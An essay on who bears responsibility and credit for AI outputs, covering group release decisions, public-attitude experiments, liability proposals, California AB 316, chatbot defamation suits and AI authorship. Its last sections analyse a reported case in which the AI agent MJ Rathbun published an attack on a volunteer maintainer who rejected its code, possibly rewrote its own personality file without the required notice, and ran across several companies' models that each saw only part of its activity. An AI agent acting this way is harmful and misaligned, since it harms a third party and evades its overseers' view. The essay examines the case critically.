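| | Testing adequate? | Filter adequate? | Monitoring adequate? | Would release the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Manager B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
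| Manager C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Company, by majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A company's decision procedure can lead it to release a model that every manager thinks is unsafe. If the model does harm, each manager can truthfully say that she opposed the release. The philosopher Philip Pettit used examples like this to argue that a group can be responsible in its own right. The managers still bear some responsibility, because they accepted a procedure that could overrule all of them at once.

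*Black Boxes, Clear Duties* (Blog of the APA, 2025) doubts that complexity creates a responsibility gap in companies, because whoever deploys an AI system usually controls its goals, its safeguards and how staff monitor it. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* similarly traces responsibility gaps to how organisations delegate tasks rather than to complexity. If that is right, a company can close many of these gaps in advance by naming the person who decides whether to release a model and giving that person the power to stop it.

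### Less credit but no less blame

Unexpected outputs can also be good, and then people ask who deserves the credit. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023), argue that carelessness is enough to make someone blameworthy for a bad result, but credit for a good one requires effort, talent or sacrifice. A student who hands in an essay by ChatGPT therefore deserves little credit if it is excellent, but she is to blame if it libels somebody. Porsdam Mann and colleagues expect this asymmetry to produce "achievement gaps", in which nobody can claim a good result as an achievement.

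*Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment testing whether the public sees it this way, with 1,802 people in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and Singapore. Each participant read about Robin, who skims a blog post and publishes it. Robin had written the post by hand, with a standard language model, or with a personalised one trained further on Robin's earlier writing, and the post was full of either useful information or harmful disinformation. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100. The table gives the differences between the average ratings, with those too small to be statistically reliable in brackets.

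| Country | Credit, standard model compared with none | Credit, personalised compared with standard | Blame, standard model compared with none | Blame, personalised compared with standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −18.5 | +14.3 | +11.4 | (+1.8) |
| United States | −24.7 | +17.6 | (+5.5) | (−2.7) |
| China | −11.8 | (+5.1) | (−3.1) | +5.3 |
| Singapore | No data | +17.6 | No data | (+3.7) |

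Participants gave Robin less credit for using a standard model than for writing unaided in all three countries with usable data; a programming error spoiled this comparison in Singapore. Using the model did not reliably reduce blame in any of the three, and British participants blamed Robin more for it. In China, the difference in blame between the two kinds of model was no longer reliable once the researchers accounted for participants' experience of AI and attitudes to technology.

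Robin earned about as much credit with the personalised model as without any model. People seem to give credit for earlier work that shaped the output, even if writing the post itself took little effort. The results on blame are harder to generalise because Robin published every post after only a quick look. Participants may have blamed Robin for that carelessness, and the experiment does not show how they would judge someone who checked the post thoroughly and still missed an error. Earp and colleagues also did not vary how surprising the post was or ask how much blame the model's developer deserved.

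### Tool or agent

In October 2018 Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait made with an image generator, for $432,500, more than 40 times its estimate. The auction house said the portrait was "not the product of a human mind". Obvious, a Paris art collective, had selected and printed the image, and it kept all the money from the sale. The code it used apparently came largely from Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old artist and programmer.

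In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) used a similar story to study how people divide responsibility. In their first study, people who saw the AI system as more human-like than average gave it a mean responsibility rating of 4.75, compared with 3.03 among the others. Seeing the system as human-like correlated more strongly with holding it responsible when the picture led to a fine for breaching copyright (.50) than when it sold at a prestigious auction (.21).

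To test whether seeing a system as human-like changes how people assign responsibility, and is not just correlated with it, the researchers ran a second study. Some participants read a story that described the AI as a tool in an artist's hands, and others read one that described it as an artist acting by itself. The second group assigned more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm, and less to the human artist. When dividing about $400,000 in prize money or fines among the people involved, they also gave a smaller share to the artist and a larger share to the technologist than the first group did.

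Describing the AI as an agent therefore moved some responsibility from one person to another, not just from people to the machine. Epstein and colleagues recruited participants on a single online platform, and their agent story changed two things at once, making the AI act more independently and sound more human. They also stress that they measured whom people hold responsible, not who ought to be. But the result gives an artist who wants credit a reason to call her software a tool, and a user who wants to avoid blame a reason to say that it acted on its own. AIhub similarly warns that treating a system's functional independence as moral agency helps people deflect responsibility.

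### Risky agents without intentions

Under many laws, liability depends on what the person who caused a harm intended or knew. If an AI system has no intentions, a company might escape liability under such a law by using the system in place of an employee. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose to prevent this with two methods that the law already uses for people.

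One way to assign responsibility is to ascribe an intention. American courts treat people who know that a result is substantially certain as if they had wanted it. Suppose Bob burns down his garage only for the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, he did not intend to destroy the car. If he knew that the fire would almost certainly destroy it, a court could still treat him as though he had intended to. Ayres and Balkin would similarly presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what they do. This presumption is a rule for assigning liability, so it is not evidence about what happens inside the program.

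The other method is to ignore intentions and compare conduct with an objective standard, such as reasonable care. A driver who injures someone by driving badly is liable even if she was doing her best. For AI, the standard would apply to the people and companies that design, train, run and use the system. Ayres and Balkin would require designers to choose training material carefully, test for risks, filter harmful output, warn users and keep the system up to date. They compare a chatbot that invents crimes to a defective product rather than to a careless journalist.

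The law sometimes requires a guilty state of mind because people who fear punishment for honest mistakes may stop speaking freely. Ayres and Balkin argue that this reason does not apply to AI programs, which have no liberty to protect and do not censor themselves out of fear. But a company worried about lawsuits could train its chatbot to say nothing critical about politicians, and readers would lose accurate information along with the false. Ayres and Balkin reply that the law does not lower its standards merely because an audience wants to hear something. Under their proposal, a chatbot company could still be liable for carelessness if its chatbot produced a false sentence about a senator, while a newspaper that printed the same sentence would be liable only if it knew, or recklessly ignored, that the sentence was false.

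Their title says that AI agents have no intentions, which nobody has established. But their proposal does not depend on this, because the designer's duty to test a model and filter its output would be just as strong if the model did intend to defame someone. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, instead draw on evidence that AI agents can persist in goals and form strategies. They propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a specific purpose, and they think the law can do this without making the system a legal person.

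### California's AB 316

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars one use of the inference from novelty to initiative. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may no longer argue in defence that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The State Assembly gave the bill its final approval by 78 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* lists labour unions among the supporters, and the California Chamber of Commerce and the industry group TechNet as opponents.

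AB 316 does not make defendants liable for everything an AI system does. They can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability or the fault of other people, according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. A company can therefore argue that nobody could have foreseen what its chatbot did, though it cannot argue that the chatbot did it by itself. The dispute is then about rates, tests and descriptions of harm. If the company knew that such an answer appears once in 100,000 conversations, its inability to predict which conversation would produce it should not help its defense much.

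The European Union has moved the other way. According to AIhub, it has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive entirely.

### Chatbots that defame people

Defamation cases show how courts deal with statements that no person wrote or meant. In an early American case, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT generated a false answer for a journalist, which stated that Walters was accused of embezzling money from a gun rights organisation. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI because the journalist had not believed the answer, ChatGPT had displayed a warning that it could be wrong, and Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless.

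Google has had less success in a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI tools. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Google failed in July to have the case thrown out. The ruling lets the suit continue but does not establish that Google is liable.

In the United States, a public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, calls Starbuck's theory of how to prove this sensational, because it relies on a chatbot that allegedly incriminated its own maker. A chatbot's statements about its maker should count for very little. In the "bread" experiment, Claude invented a reason for a word it had not written. A chatbot asked whether its developer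 has a grudge against someone can likewise produce a plausible confession without access to what the company's staff know. Complaints would be much better evidence. If a man tells a company that its chatbot keeps falsely calling him a criminal, and the company does nothing, its staff know about the falsehood.

In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false claims in AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. ynet's *תקדים דרמטי* (2026), a report in Hebrew, notes that AI companies usually argue that they merely summarise information from the internet. Under the ruling, a company is responsible if its system invents or distorts facts. An invented claim has no other publisher to sue, so in this case the output's novelty counts against the company. Google is contesting the ruling, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims*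 (2026).

### Authorship

Courts have been just as unwilling to give AI systems credit for new works. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register copyright in *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, an image generated by a system he called the Creativity Machine. He named the machine as the sole author and himself as the owner. The US Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), holding that American copyright law requires a human author. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026, so the ruling stands.

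The result did not depend on whether the image was new or good. It also left open how much a person must contribute to be the author of something made with AI, because Thaler had insisted that the machine made the image alone. Someone who writes a prompt, rejects 50 pictures and repaints half of the last one has a much better claim to authorship, at least of the parts she painted. Thaler had also lost a similar case over patents, because American law requires an inventor to be human.

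*AI and the Responsibility-Bearing Status of Authorship* connects the dispute over authorship with the question of who can bear responsibility, as medical journals already do. Porsdam Mann and colleagues examine the four conditions that an international committee of journal editors sets for authors, and find that a language model can arguably meet two of them, by contributing to the research and by drafting the text. It cannot approve the final version in the sense the committee intends, or answer for mistakes in the work. They recommend that researchers acknowledge a model's substantial contributions without listing it as an author. By this standard, the signature "Claude, Anthropic" on the invariant subspace paper is accurate about who found the proof, but Anthropic's researchers would have had to answer for any error in the paper.

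### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

The agent MJ Rathbun published an attack on a volunteer programmer after he rejected its code. The case is a useful test because at least three parties might be responsible. Suppose the agent's anonymous operator is telling the truth and did not order the attack or read it beforehand.

The operator is still to blame. Nobody could have predicted that post about that man, but an agent with a combative personality file, its own blog and nobody checking its drafts was likely to publish something hurtful eventually. A rule that it must ask before writing about a named person would probably have prevented this. Instead, the operator told it to respond without asking. The operator is not much less to blame if the agent itself wrote the most aggressive lines in the file. According to The Shamblog, the agent had instructions to tell the user whenever it changed the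 file. So the operator wrote the lines, ignored a notice about them, or relied on an agent that failed to give one. Leaving the agent running for six days after the attack is even harder to excuse, because by then the harm was no longer unforeseen.

The developers' share of the responsibility is less certain. The operator switched between models from several companies so that none of them could see everything the agent was doing. But Shambaugh points out that the personality file was in plain English and used none of the tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards. A developer should expect users to write such files and should test what its models do with them. How much blame it deserves depends on how often its model would write an attack like this and how hard it would have been to prevent. The makers of OpenClaw, the program that ran the agent, also supplied a default file that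 encouraged agents to rewrite it.

If Shambaugh sued the operator in California, AB 316 would rule out the defence that the agent acted autonomously. He would still have to find the operator and prove the rest of his case, including that the post contained false statements of fact, not just insulting opinions. Under Ayres and Balkin's proposal, the court would decide whether the operator had taken reasonable care, and would not need to decide whether the agent wanted revenge or merely wanted its code accepted.

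### What would make the agent blameworthy

Some philosophers think an AI system could itself be responsible. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* reports that List, for example, compares AI systems to organisations. MJ Rathbun would be blameworthy only if several things were true that nobody has shown to be true.

To be responsible, the agent would have to have published the attack in pursuit of its own aim, not merely one from its file, and be able to respond to moral reasons. Researchers could test the second condition by running copies of the agent up to the moment before the attack, then telling some that the maintainer is an unpaid volunteer whom the post would hurt and telling others an irrelevant fact. If the first group usually held back, however the researchers phrased the information, and the second group went ahead, the agent would be sensitive to the right kind of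 reason. Keshet would ask for more, since he thinks a responsible agent's states must mean something to it and it must be able to regard its actions as its own.

Blaming the agent would also require it to be one continuing thing. A person who apologises can remember what she did and feel bad about it. The agent later published an apology, but its operator kept changing the model behind it. If one company's model wrote the attack and another's wrote the apology, both came from the same agent only if the agent consists of its files and accounts, regardless of which model is reading them.

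*Find the Gap* argues that machines cannot be morally responsible because they lack the moral and emotional experiences that would make them vulnerable to people's blame. If a model writes attacks, engineers could retrain it without blaming it, just as a mechanic repairs faulty brakes without blaming them. Whether any AI system has such experiences is part of the unsettled dispute about consciousness. *Find the Gap* adds that people in large organisations often lack this vulnerability too, because their roles keep them away from those they might harm.

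Even if an AI system met all these conditions, the people behind it would not automatically be excused. When a manager tells a hot-tempered new employee to answer complaints without checking with anyone, and the employee publishes an attack on a customer, both are to blame.
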